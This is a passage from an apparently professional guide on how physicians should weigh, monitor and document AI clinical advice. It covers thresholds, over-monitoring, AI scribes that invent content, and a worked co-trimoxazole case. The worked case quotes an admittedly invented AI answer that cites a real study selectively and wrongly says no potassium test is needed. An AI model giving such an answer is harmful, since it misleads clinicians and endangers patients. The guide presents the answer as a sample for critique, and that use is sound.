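In 1,000 patients, a check on day 3 would catch about 6 high INRs if the tool's estimate is right, and about 14 if the doctor's is. A doctor therefore shouldn't drop a routine check because an AI tool called the risk low. Doing so would mean relying on the tool a second time, when the check is there partly to catch cases where the tool is wrong.

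Doubt is also a reason for an **earlier first check**, as long as the measurement has had time to change. For spironolactone, a doctor who isn't sure that the AI accounted for the patient's weak kidneys could add Alberta's day 3 test to the usual one at a week. She should keep the later test because a normal result on day 3 doesn't rule out a slow rise. The warfarin table shows what she would lose by moving her only check earlier instead.

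A **lower action threshold** catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Suppose the warfarin clinic starts to act on a smaller rise in the INR on day 3, which raises the sensitivity from 70% to 85% and cuts the specificity from 95% to 85%. It then catches about 22 high INRs instead of 18, but false alarms rise from 48 to 145. The lower threshold should therefore trigger a simple step, usually a repeat test. For spironolactone, the doctor could repeat the test within a few days if potassium passes 5.0, but reduce the dose only when it reaches 5.5. The Specialist Pharmacy Service advises against starting the drug when potassium is above 5.0.

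A **shorter commitment** usually means a time-limited trial of the drug. That doesn't suit apixaban, because a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for an appointment loses her protection against stroke. The doctor should instead book an early review and keep the supply going.

Extra checks a doctor adds because of doubt need their own end date. For example, if three potassium results over a month are normal and the dose hasn't changed, the patient can return to the standard schedule. Without an end date, the patient could still be having extra blood tests the following summer because the doctor was unsure about one answer in October.

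### Why to fix thresholds before the results arrive

Monitoring can correct a wrong recommendation only if the physician lets the results change her mind. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

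The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating:

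| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Drug that worked: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and rated a useless drug almost the same as a good one. They probably judged the drug by the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% each time, and gave little weight to patients who recovered without it.

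Following the labels also made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, physicians treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. But too little data can't fully explain the error. In the second experiment, physicians treated an average of 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. About 70% of each group recovered, yet physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47.

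A sceptical attitude didn't clearly help. In the first experiment, which measured attitudes, neither physicians' general views on AI nor their perception of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

The physicians did all of this in one sitting, with a disease nobody knew anything about, and weren't told whether anyone had validated the system. Deferring to it may have been reasonable at first, but was harder to defend after dozens of contrary results. As in Qazi's first trial, no group received the same advice from a human expert. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public without presenting the classification as an AI's, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

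Even so, the results are a good reason to write down thresholds in advance. A doctor who believes the AI's claim that a patient will tolerate spironolactone may decide that a potassium of 5.7 probably came from a damaged sample. If she has already written "above 5.5, reduce to 25 mg on alternate days and retest", she can still repeat a doubtful sample, but she needs a reason to break her own rule and can't quietly change the limit to fit the result.

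This is an inference, because none of the physicians in the experiments set a threshold, and they were learning about a drug across many patients instead of monitoring a single patient. Glasziou and colleagues offer more direct support from ordinary practice. They suggest that doctors adjust treatment badly partly because they haven't planned how to respond to a result and partly because they see each result without the earlier ones beside it.

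A threshold for benefit needs more care than one for harm. If most patients recover anyway, one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the drug worked. The doctor should decide beforehand how much improvement she would expect without treatment and count only improvement beyond that as a benefit.

### The cost of too much monitoring

Every extra test a physician orders because they doubt an answer can lead to a wrong decision, even if ordering it feels safe. Suppose a patient taking spironolactone for heart failure has stable potassium, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over the seven checks that SIGN recommends in the first year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). If the physician responds by stopping spironolactone, the patient loses a drug that lowers their risk of death.

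Glasziou and colleagues describe an old audit of blood tests for the heart drug digoxin at a British teaching hospital. The auditors could find no logic behind more than 80% of the requests, and about one result in four led to an inappropriate clinical decision. Doctors who adjust a dose after every small change in a measurement can also make the measurement swing more widely than if they had left the dose alone.

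More frequent measurement doesn't reliably help patients. In one trial, children with asthma who measured their breathing only when they had symptoms had fewer days of symptoms than those who measured it every day. In a trial of monitoring drug levels in epilepsy, the proportion of patients free of seizures was similar with monitoring (38%) and without it (41%).

A test that couldn't change the treatment only adds expense and worry. For example, most people who take low-dose aspirin to prevent a stroke are never tested for how well their platelets stick together.

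### Harms that monitoring can't catch

The formula for harms caught multiplies the risk by the share of harms still preventable when the check is done. If that share is zero, the check catches no preventable harms, no matter how accurate the test is or how often the doctor repeats it.

A brain bleed on apixaban is close to this case, because it can come on within minutes in a patient whose last results were all normal. A severe allergic reaction to a first dose is just as sudden. Kidney tests and blood counts are still worth doing for a patient on apixaban, because failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly and a blood count may reveal a slow bleed in the gut.

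Other harms may be detectable but irreversible. The 2026 European guideline advises against several heart failure drugs in pregnancy, including spironolactone, because they can harm the fetus. A scan might reveal the damage, but stopping the drug then wouldn't undo it.

Too low a dose of a blood thinner gives no sign until the patient has a stroke.

In all these situations, closer monitoring after treatment starts would add little protection, so a doubtful recommendation needs a different decision beforehand, such as choosing another drug or getting a specialist's opinion. If the doctor still isn't sure that the benefit of apixaban outweighs the risk of a brain bleed in her patient, monthly blood tests won't reduce that risk. She should ask a cardiologist before the patient takes the first tablet.

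## Writing the reasoning in the patient record

Suppose the cardiologist supports treatment and the patient starts apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day. Six months later, a different doctor renews the prescription. He knows that the usual dose is 5 mg, so he may take the lower dose for an error and raise it. A note in the record such as "2.5 mg because she is 84 and weighs 55 kg" could prevent this.

### What the next clinician needs to know

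Information often gets lost between visits. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* describes a review of 2,057 consultations in English general practice. The reviewers found 89 in which a clinician missed, or may have missed, a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis. Problems with following up and tracking diagnostic information contributed to 43 of the 89. The review didn't test whether writing down the clinician's reasoning would have prevented any of them.

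Doubt is especially likely to go unrecorded. About half of the working diagnoses in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, a study at a UK hospital, named a single condition, and nearly three quarters of those were recorded with no mention of uncertainty. Some of these cases were probably straightforward. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* argues that recording doubt could help later clinicians tell a suspected diagnosis from a confirmed one. This is plausible but not an empirical finding.

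### How an AI suggestion spreads through the record

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, 2026) tested what happens when one AI tool reads what another has written. Using hospital records that predate LLMs, they had one model add a possible diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the patient's record. A second model then summarised the hospital stay. The main model they tested repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

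In a single summary, the models nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. The models in *Possible or Definite?* made this error far more often with findings that clinicians had hedged. A diagnosis recorded only as a possibility can still do harm. A physician on Liu's team judged 14 of 24 added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 had carried over into the summary, and five of those seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

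The original note also stays in the record, so each new summary could repeat its diagnosis. If each summary had a 24.6% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of four would repeat it is 68% (1 − 0.754⁴). This assumes the summaries are independent, which is unlikely, and Liu and colleagues did not test repeated rounds.

Physicians spread errors in the same way by copying old notes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in the copied text of 86% of 173 notes from a US intensive care unit. Most of the errors were in the assessment and plan, where the reasoning belongs. After the team had restarted dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, one note still described stopping it. The study didn't check typed text, so it can't show that copying causes more errors than typing.

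Labelling a suggestion as AI-generated lets a colleague judge it accordingly. Liu and colleagues did not test labelled suggestions, so it is unknown whether later AI tools would preserve the label.

### Tracing an error to its source

Reviewers can't trace an error if the record gives only a conclusion. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* reported that poor documentation made it impossible to judge the diagnosis in 61.9% of records. Grattan and colleagues could find copied passages because the hospital's software stores the origin of every character. AI text that a physician pastes into a note needs a similar record of its origin, or it will look like her own work.

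Recording the physician's first view, the AI's advice and her final decision is even more useful, because once the right answer is known, the clinic can tell whether she relied on the AI too much or too little.

Patients can also find errors when they read their notes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 255 of 433 patients who reported a mistake described at least one that could affect the diagnostic process.

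### Whether having to give a reason changes the decision

The best evidence on recording reasons comes from research on antibiotic prescribing rather than AI. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) report a randomized trial in which some clinicians had to justify prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections. The electronic record displayed the guideline and prompted them to write a reason.

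MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who received the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The control group's fall was more than half as large, even without the prompt. The prompt accounted for about 7 percentage points of the reduction (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1, reported in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*).

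A smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), found no effect from a prompt warning clinicians that an empty box would put "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all 28 clinicians, including those who never saw the prompt, which left little room for the prompt to help. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose again after the main trial ended.

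The prompt combined a reminder of the guideline, a reason that colleagues could read, and some typing that a clinician could avoid by cancelling the order. The trial can't show which of these mattered. Still, a physician who has to write why she followed an AI tool will probably notice sometimes that she can't. She would lose that benefit if she let an AI tool write the reason for her.

### What to write

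A full entry has eight parts:

1. The tool and the date. An update may change the tool's answer.
2. The question in brief, including the patient facts the physician supplied. A colleague can then see whether she left out the weight.
3. The gist of the answer, in a sentence that attributes it to the tool.
4. What she checked and against what. "Dose checked against the label" tells a colleague more than "verified".
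5. The decision and the reason it suits this patient.
6. The remaining doubt, such as an untested interaction or conflicting trials.
7. The monitoring plan, with the results that would change treatment and the person who will act on them.
8. What she told the patient, including which symptoms to watch for and, where it mattered, the part the AI tool played.

If the physician has time to record only one part, it should be the fifth. She can test her reason by asking whether it would be equally true of most other patients with the same disease, as "Apixaban prevents strokes" would be. A reason such as "She is 84 and weighs 55 kg" is specific to the patient.

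The sixth part can be uncomfortable to write because patients may read it. *Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records and Information Practices in Mental Health Care Contexts* found that some clinicians leave out suspected diagnoses for fear of alarming patients, even though colleagues may need them at handover. It is usually better to discuss the suspicion with the patient before writing it down.

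Most decisions don't need all eight parts:

| Situation | What to record |
|---|---|
| The lookup answered a general question or confirmed a routine plan | The usual note, without mentioning the tool |
| The tool pointed out a fact that the physician then confirmed elsewhere | One line with the fact and its source |
| The tool's advice changed a decision that could do little harm | One line naming the tool, the advice and the reason for following it |
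| The tool's advice affected a decision that could do serious harm, or one based on mixed evidence | A full entry |
| The physician rejected advice on a serious matter | A full entry, including the reason for rejecting it |

### Whether every lookup needs an entry

In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), a lawyer interviewed for the article advises physicians to record whether they used AI, whether they followed it, and why. He doesn't distinguish between important and trivial uses. The average active OpenEvidence user submits about 40 queries a month, so recording every one would take only about 40 minutes a month at one minute per entry.

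Clutter in the record is the bigger problem, because a colleague who has to read through ten entries about lookups that changed nothing may miss the one that explains an unusual dose.

Recording only the advice that influenced a decision has two drawbacks. Physicians may not notice when an answer has swayed them, and the record would give little evidence of how often the tool is right. A log kept automatically outside the patient's notes would address both problems without cluttering the notes. The physician can then reserve the notes for advice that, as far as she can tell, affected the decision, and for advice she rejected on a serious matter.

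### Whether to keep the prompt and the output

Lawyers quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* would keep most AI material out of the clinical note. Flynn would decide what belongs there by asking whether an output materially informed or documented a decision. Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the record, keep drafts and advice under a retention policy, and store logs and confidence scores in technical files. Flynn also warns that keeping too much creates litigation risks.

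Deleting AI transcripts of visits prevents researchers from checking the notes against what people said. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog account of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, reports that most US hospitals delete these transcripts once the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice claims.

For advice that warrants a full entry, the hospital should keep the exact prompt and output in a separate store that colleagues can find from the note. If the tool recommends a wrong dose, the prompt shows whether the patient's weight was missing or the tool mishandled it. Asking the question again later can't replace the original record, because the answer may have changed, as ChatGPT's did for the chest pain case.

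Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence for keeping long AI outputs out of the notes. When AI summaries made up half of a record, the main model's later summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when copied human text filled the same space. This is a modest effect, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. AI rewording of copied notes caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the loss seems to come from what the AI summaries contain.

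A hospital also has to decide what happens to everything else the software produces. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) points out that a single transcription can leave audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each with its own privacy and retention risks. The hospital should set deletion dates in advance, so that nobody has to choose what to delete after a patient is harmed.

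### Privacy when patient data go into an outside tool

Public chatbots store prompts, so typing in identifying information may break US health privacy law, according to Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Charting with AI*. Answering the apixaban question requires the patient's age, weight, creatinine and other drugs, but not her name, date of birth or record number. Pasting in a whole clinic letter is quicker, but the letter usually includes all three identifiers.

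Even with the name removed, the facts that make the answer useful may identify a patient who has a very rare disease. The physician then needs to use a tool that the hospital has approved for patient data, or ask a colleague. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes one solution, an LLM that runs on a Belgian hospital's own computers inside its record system. In a one-month pilot, 64% of the 28 physicians used it daily. This shows that such a system is practical, but it doesn't show that the system's advice is right.

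The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that an unapproved AI transcription tool at one hospital recorded patient information discussed in a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

### Writing at the time

The case for writing reasons down promptly rests on argument, because none of the studies discussed here compares reasons that physicians wrote at the time with reasons they wrote later. If the patient on apixaban has a serious bleed, the doctor will then know which risk mattered most, and may sincerely remember having given it more thought than she did. An entry she wrote before the bleed can't be influenced by the outcome.

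The doctor can write the entry quickly because she noted her leading plan and main doubt before she asked the tool. She can copy that line into the record and add the rest before the next patient. In an emergency, she should treat the patient first. If she later remembers something relevant, she can add it under the date she writes it and leave the original entry unchanged.

### How entries go wrong

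A note that reads "AI consulted, agree" shows that the physician used a tool, but not what she asked, what it recommended or why she agreed. Pasted AI text may be longer, but a colleague can't tell which parts of it the physician believes. The second example below concerns a patient with unexplained tiredness.

| Failure | Poor line | Improved line |
|---|---|---|
| Bare agreement | "AI consulted about apixaban, agree." | "AI tool advised apixaban 5 mg twice daily. The label gives 2.5 mg at age 84 and 55 kg, so I prescribed 2.5 mg." |
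| Pasted text without judgment | "Differential includes adrenal insufficiency." | "AI tool raised adrenal insufficiency. I think it unlikely: blood pressure, sodium and potassium are normal, and she takes no steroids. Not tested. Reconsider if she loses weight or faints." |

An AI model could still misread the second improved line. Liu and colleagues note that a clinician may mention a cancer's return, calling it "unlikely", only because the patient keeps asking about it, and that an AI model may then treat it as a diagnosis under active consideration. The physician should leave out the tool's mention of adrenal insufficiency if nobody would benefit from knowing about it.

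Reasons written after a bad outcome are harder to spot, particularly now that an LLM can write a fluent justification for almost any decision. Such a justification may be medically correct but still give a false account of what the physician thought.

AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, can create the same problem even when nobody intends to mislead. Ontario's procurement agency gave two simulated recordings to the vendors of 20 systems that it later approved. According to the auditor, nine of the systems invented content, including blood tests and referrals that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites two studies with far fewer inventions. One found 1 invention and 6 omissions in 50 notes, and the other found 2 inventions and 25 omissions in 100 summaries.

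An invented plan is particularly misleading because a colleague will assume that someone thought it through. *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in *The Lancet*, warns that notes will be hard to resist when they already look complete. The Ontario auditor recommends that scribe software require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would at least interrupt the physician, but she could click the confirmation as automatically as she signs a note.

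*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* suggests instead that the software ask physicians to confirm or refine key conclusions rather than fill them in itself. A stricter version, also untested in the studies discussed here, would have the scribe draft the patient's history but leave the assessment and plan for the physician to write.

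## A worked case: an antibiotic that can raise potassium

A 78-year-old woman has a urinary infection and takes ramipril and spironolactone for heart failure. Her potassium this morning was 4.8 mmol/L, towards the top of the normal range. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, was 48, which is moderately low. The laboratory reports that the bacteria are sensitive to cefalexin and to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, also known as co-trimoxazole.

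Before she consults an AI tool, her doctor writes: "Co-trimoxazole or cefalexin? Potassium?" She then gives the tool all the facts above and asks a neutral question. The patient is invented, and so is the tool's answer:

> A seven-day course of co-trimoxazole is safe for this patient. A large British study of older adults found no increase in deaths after trimethoprim. Serious rises in potassium are uncommon with short courses, so no blood test is needed.

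### Opening the cited study

The study exists. *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes* (Crellin, Mansfield and colleagues, 2018) examined 422,514 urinary infections in 178,238 British patients aged 65 and over. It compared outcomes in the 14 days after trimethoprim with those after amoxicillin and three other antibiotics. The tool reported the finding on deaths correctly: the odds of death after trimethoprim were 0.90 times the odds after amoxicillin (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.07).

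But the same abstract reports that the odds of high potassium were 2.27 times as high after trimethoprim, and the odds of a hospital admission with acute kidney injury were 1.72 times as high. Crellin and colleagues also estimated how many extra cases 1,000 courses of trimethoprim would cause if doctors prescribed it instead of amoxicillin. Their estimates depend on whether the patient takes a renin-angiotensin blocker (such as ramipril), a potassium-sparing diuretic (such as spironolactone) or both:

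| Other drugs | Extra cases of high potassium | Extra admissions with kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Neither type | 1 | 2 |
| One type | 2 | 2 |
| Both types | 18 | 11 |

"Uncommon" fairly describes the first two rows, which cover more than 98% of the infections in the study, but this patient takes both types of drug.

Trimethoprim multiplies the risk by a similar amount in every group, but patients taking both types of drug start from a much higher risk. With an odds ratio of 2.27, 18 extra cases per 1,000 courses correspond to about 15 cases of high potassium with amoxicillin and 33 with trimethoprim. The same calculation for kidney injury gives about 16 and 27.

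These figures are rough. Only 3,440 of the trimethoprim courses and 418 of the amoxicillin courses went to patients on both types. If the baseline of 15 is right, the confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to about 7 to 34 extra cases. Doctors may have tested potassium more often in patients they were worried about, which would inflate the estimate, or avoided trimethoprim in the frailest patients, which would shrink it. The study covered trimethoprim alone, but this matters little for potassium because trimethoprim is the component known to raise it.

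Crellin and colleagues advise doctors to consider another antibiotic for high-risk patients and, if there is none, to monitor potassium and kidney function. They add that the British product information for trimethoprim already advised such monitoring in 2018. Dutch guidelines also advise potassium tests for high-risk patients on co-trimoxazole, according to *Co-trimoxazole induced hyperkalemia and potassium monitoring in hospitalized patients* (Plantaz, Veldman and colleagues, 2020). The claim that "no blood test is needed" already looks wrong for this patient, but the doctor should still check the current label for the product she would prescribe.

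### What is settled: potassium rises

The kidney gets rid of potassium partly by exchanging it for sodium, which it takes back through channels near the end of its tubules. Trimethoprim blocks these channels, much as the diuretic amiloride does, and cuts the potassium lost in urine by about 40%. Ramipril and spironolactone weaken the effect of aldosterone, the hormone that normally drives this exchange. All three drugs therefore hinder the same route for clearing potassium in this patient.

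Large studies from Ontario are consistent with the mechanism. *Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole-induced hyperkalemia in patients receiving inhibitors of the renin-angiotensin system* (2010) examined patients aged 66 and over who took ramipril or a similar drug. The odds of a hospital admission with high potassium were 6.7 times as high after co-trimoxazole as after amoxicillin (4.5 to 10.0). *Trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole and risk of sudden death among patients taking spironolactone* (Antoniou, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier result from the same researchers, in which the risk for patients on spironolactone was more than 12 times as high.

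More recently, Butterhoff, Derijks and colleagues (2024), in *Sulfamethoxazole-Trimethoprim-Induced Hyperkalemia in Hospitalized Patients Using Potassium-Sparing Drugs*, found an odds ratio of 1.65 among Dutch inpatients, much lower than 12. They still calculated one extra case of high potassium for every 19.5 patients given co-trimoxazole, or about 51 per 1,000, because high potassium was already common in these inpatients. When an AI answer quotes an odds ratio, the doctor also needs the starting risk.

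A tool could also cite a study that seems to find no interaction. In *Hyperkalemic effect of drug–drug interaction between esaxerenone and trimethoprim*, a Japanese pilot study of a drug related to spironolactone, potassium rose by a median of 1.0 with trimethoprim and 0.6 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only eight patients.

### What is mixed: deaths

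In *Co-trimoxazole and sudden death in patients receiving inhibitors of renin-angiotensin system*, Fralick, Macdonald and colleagues (2014) compared older Ontarians who died suddenly soon after taking an antibiotic with similar patients who took one and survived. All were taking ramipril or a related drug. The odds of sudden death within 14 days were 1.54 times as high with co-trimoxazole as with amoxicillin (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.84).

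Fralick and colleagues put the absolute risk at about three sudden deaths per 1,000 prescriptions of co-trimoxazole, against one with amoxicillin. This threefold difference is twice as large as the adjusted odds ratio of 1.54. Much of the gap is probably because sicker patients received co-trimoxazole. If the adjusted ratio is right, about two of the three deaths would have happened anyway (3 ÷ 1.54), which leaves one extra death per 1,000 prescriptions.

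For patients on spironolactone, Antoniou and colleagues found a larger odds ratio, 2.46 (1.55 to 3.90), and death rates of 7.4 per 1,000 courses with co-trimoxazole and 3.5 with amoxicillin. When they matched patients more closely, the ratio fell to 1.94 and its interval (0.93 to 4.04) included 1, or no effect. The absolute rates are also uncertain. They are based on 215 deaths after co-trimoxazole, but the main analysis included only 86, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Half of the patients in the main analysis were 86 or older, so the rates for a woman of 78 are probably lower.

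Crellin's finding doesn't refute these results, because it covers deaths from any cause. Among patients on drugs like ramipril, only 6 of 542 deaths within 14 days had a code that suggested sudden death. If trimethoprim doubled such deaths, the total would rise by about 1%, far too little for the study to detect. Within seven days, the odds of death in this group were 1.51 times as high with trimethoprim as with amoxicillin, but the confidence interval (0.87 to 2.65) is consistent with both Fralick's result and no effect.

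Neither Ontario study of deaths had potassium measurements. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Co-trimoxazole and sudden death in patients receiving inhibitors of renin-angiotensin system* (which shares its title with Fralick's paper) therefore warned doctors not to be swayed too much by an attractive mechanism. Ciprofloxacin, which isn't known to raise potassium, was also associated with more sudden deaths in both studies. It can disturb the heart's rhythm in another way, but doctors also tend to prescribe it for more serious infections, and they might do the same with co-trimoxazole.

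Taking both drugs seems more likely than not to raise a patient's risk of death slightly, though the evidence is far from proof. The doctor can choose an antibiotic without settling this question.

### With cefalexin available

The doctor prescribes cefalexin. Crellin and colleagues found no increase in high potassium or kidney injury with cefalexin compared with amoxicillin. *Risk of antimicrobial-associated organ injury among the older adults*, a systematic review, reports that the odds of kidney injury were 1.9 times as high with trimethoprim as with nitrofurantoin, another common drug for urinary infections. It also reports similar odds for cefalexin and nitrofurantoin.

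For every 56 patients like this one who take cefalexin instead, about one avoids a recorded episode of high potassium (1,000 ÷ 18). But using cefalexin adds some pressure towards antibiotic resistance. British guidance at the time of Crellin's study did not recommend it for simple urinary infections, and doctors used it mainly when bacteria resisted the usual drugs. The risk of resistance is a good reason not to give cefalexin to everyone, but a weak reason to withhold it from a patient for whom the alternative is this risky.

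The doctor still has to ask about allergies and check the dose against the patient's kidney function. The antibiotic doesn't require an extra potassium test, so the patient goes back to her usual schedule of potassium tests for spironolactone.

### When cefalexin is ruled out

Suppose instead that cefalexin once gave this patient a severe allergic reaction. The doctor asks the laboratory which other antibiotics would work and compares their risks:

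| Antibiotic | Sudden deaths per 1,000 courses, patients on spironolactone (Antoniou) | High potassium, compared with amoxicillin (Crellin) | Kidney injury, compared with amoxicillin (Crellin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | 3.9 | No increase | No increase |
| Ciprofloxacin | 5.4 | No clear increase | 1.48 times the odds |
| Co-trimoxazole (trimethoprim alone in Crellin) | 7.4 | 2.27 times the odds | 1.72 times the odds |

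The death rates are not adjusted for how ill the patients were, so they are better for ranking the drugs than for predicting a patient's risk.

Nitrofurantoin looks best if the infection is confined to the bladder and the bacteria are sensitive to it. It works less well when kidney function is reduced, and an eGFR of 48 is low enough to warrant checking the label. Antoniou's team is more wary of it than the table suggests. In their earlier study, it more than doubled the risk of high potassium in patients on spironolactone, though the risk was much higher with co-trimoxazole. They advise considering another drug until someone shows that nitrofurantoin is safe with spironolactone.

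Ciprofloxacin would avoid most of the potassium risk, but it can damage tendons and disturb the heart's rhythm. If untreated, the infection could spread to her kidneys or blood, and none of these studies measured that risk.

In the rest of this example, the bacteria resist nitrofurantoin, ciprofloxacin once ruptured one of the patient's tendons, and a three-day course would be too short. Co-trimoxazole with close monitoring is then a reasonable choice, and the tool was right about the drug but wrong about the blood test.

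### The monitoring plan

The potassium thresholds below come from the British spironolactone guidance cited in the monitoring section. Applying them to co-trimoxazole is an assumption, and the entries marked with an asterisk are also assumptions.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Potassium 4.8 and creatinine, both from today |
| First test | Day 3* |
| Later tests | Day 5, then two days after the last tablet* |
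| Potassium 5.5 or less | Continue the antibiotic |
| Above 5.5 but below 6.0 | Hold the antibiotic and retest within 24 hours. If still above 5.5, replace it* |
| 6.0 or more | Stop the antibiotic and go to the emergency department the same day* |
| Creatinine more than 50% above baseline | Same-day review* |
| Spironolactone | Pause today. Restart after the last test if potassium is 5.0 or less, and test again a week later* |
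| Symptoms to report | Muscle weakness, palpitations, fainting, vomiting, diarrhoea, passing little urine, fever or back pain |

Fralick and colleagues note that co-trimoxazole can raise potassium quickly. In a Mexican case report by Barrera-Salas, Hernández-Salcedo and Valencia-López, a woman on a drug of the same general kind as ramipril had severely high potassium on her third day of co-trimoxazole. One case can't establish the usual timing, but it shows that a first test after a week could be too late. If the patient starts on a Thursday, day 3 is a Saturday, so the doctor has to know who will take the blood and who will read the result.

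By the 13% limit from the earlier potassium example, this patient's level has to rise from 4.8 to about 5.4 before normal variation becomes an unlikely explanation. Fralick and colleagues cite a study in which potassium rose by at least 0.36 in about 80% of patients on co-trimoxazole. A rise of 0.36 would take this patient to about 5.2. On its own, that result could be normal variation, but the doctor shouldn't dismiss it, because the drug tends to raise potassium by about that much. The test on day 5 will show whether the level is still climbing.

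Trimethoprim makes the kidney excrete less creatinine even when it filters as well as before. A small rise in creatinine can therefore look like kidney injury when there is none. A large rise, or one that comes with rising potassium or little urine, needs prompt review.

If pausing spironolactone removed its effect immediately and completely, the patient's risk would fall from 18 extra cases per 1,000 (the last row of Crellin's table) to 2 (the middle row). The real benefit is probably smaller, because spironolactone keeps working for some days after the last tablet, and patients who need both drugs tend to have weaker hearts and kidneys, which a pause doesn't change. None of the studies discussed here tested a pause.

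The main danger of a pause is that nobody restarts the drug. *Drug-Induced Electrolyte Disturbances in Older Adults Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a review, describes a British cohort where 32% of patients left hospital with their ramipril-type drug stopped. Stopping it was associated with worse survival, though sicker patients may have been more likely to have it stopped. The review reports that current recommendations favour keeping such drugs and looking first at other causes of raised potassium. Here the other cause is the antibiotic, which the patient needs for a week. Ramipril continues, and pausing spironolactone for about that week, with a restart date in the record, seems a fair compromise.

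### What the day 3 test would catch

If 1,000 patients like this one take co-trimoxazole without pausing spironolactone, about 33 will develop high potassium within two weeks, according to the estimate from Crellin's figures. "High" here means 6.0 or more, the cutoff that study used for blood tests.

The remaining inputs are invented. On day 3, potassium averages 5.7 in these 33 patients and 5.2 in the other 967. In both groups, individual results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3.

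| Doctor acts on a day 3 result | Caught before reaching 6.0, out of 33 | False alarms among the other 967 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5.0 | 27 | 723 |
| Above 5.5 | 19 | 153 |

A threshold of 5.0 would flag three in four patients, because they started at 4.8 and the drug usually raises potassium a little. Acting above 5.5 misses eight more of the 33 than acting above 5.0, but the day 5 test gives the doctor a second chance to find them. With either threshold, about five patients have already reached 6.0 by day 3, so the test comes too late to prevent the rise, but the doctor can then treat them.

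Even at a potassium threshold of 5.5, most alarms are false, so the plan is to pause the antibiotic for a day rather than give up the only suitable drug after one result.

On these assumptions, the day 3 test prevents about as many high potassium levels (19) as giving all 1,000 patients a safer antibiotic would (18). But switching antibiotics causes no false alarms and avoids about 11 admissions with kidney injury, which a potassium test does little to prevent. Monitoring is therefore the second choice here, for patients who can't take the safer antibiotic.

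### The note

The doctor writes this entry on the first day of treatment, with the tool's name in place of "AI tool". It fits the eight parts of a full entry into about 100 words:

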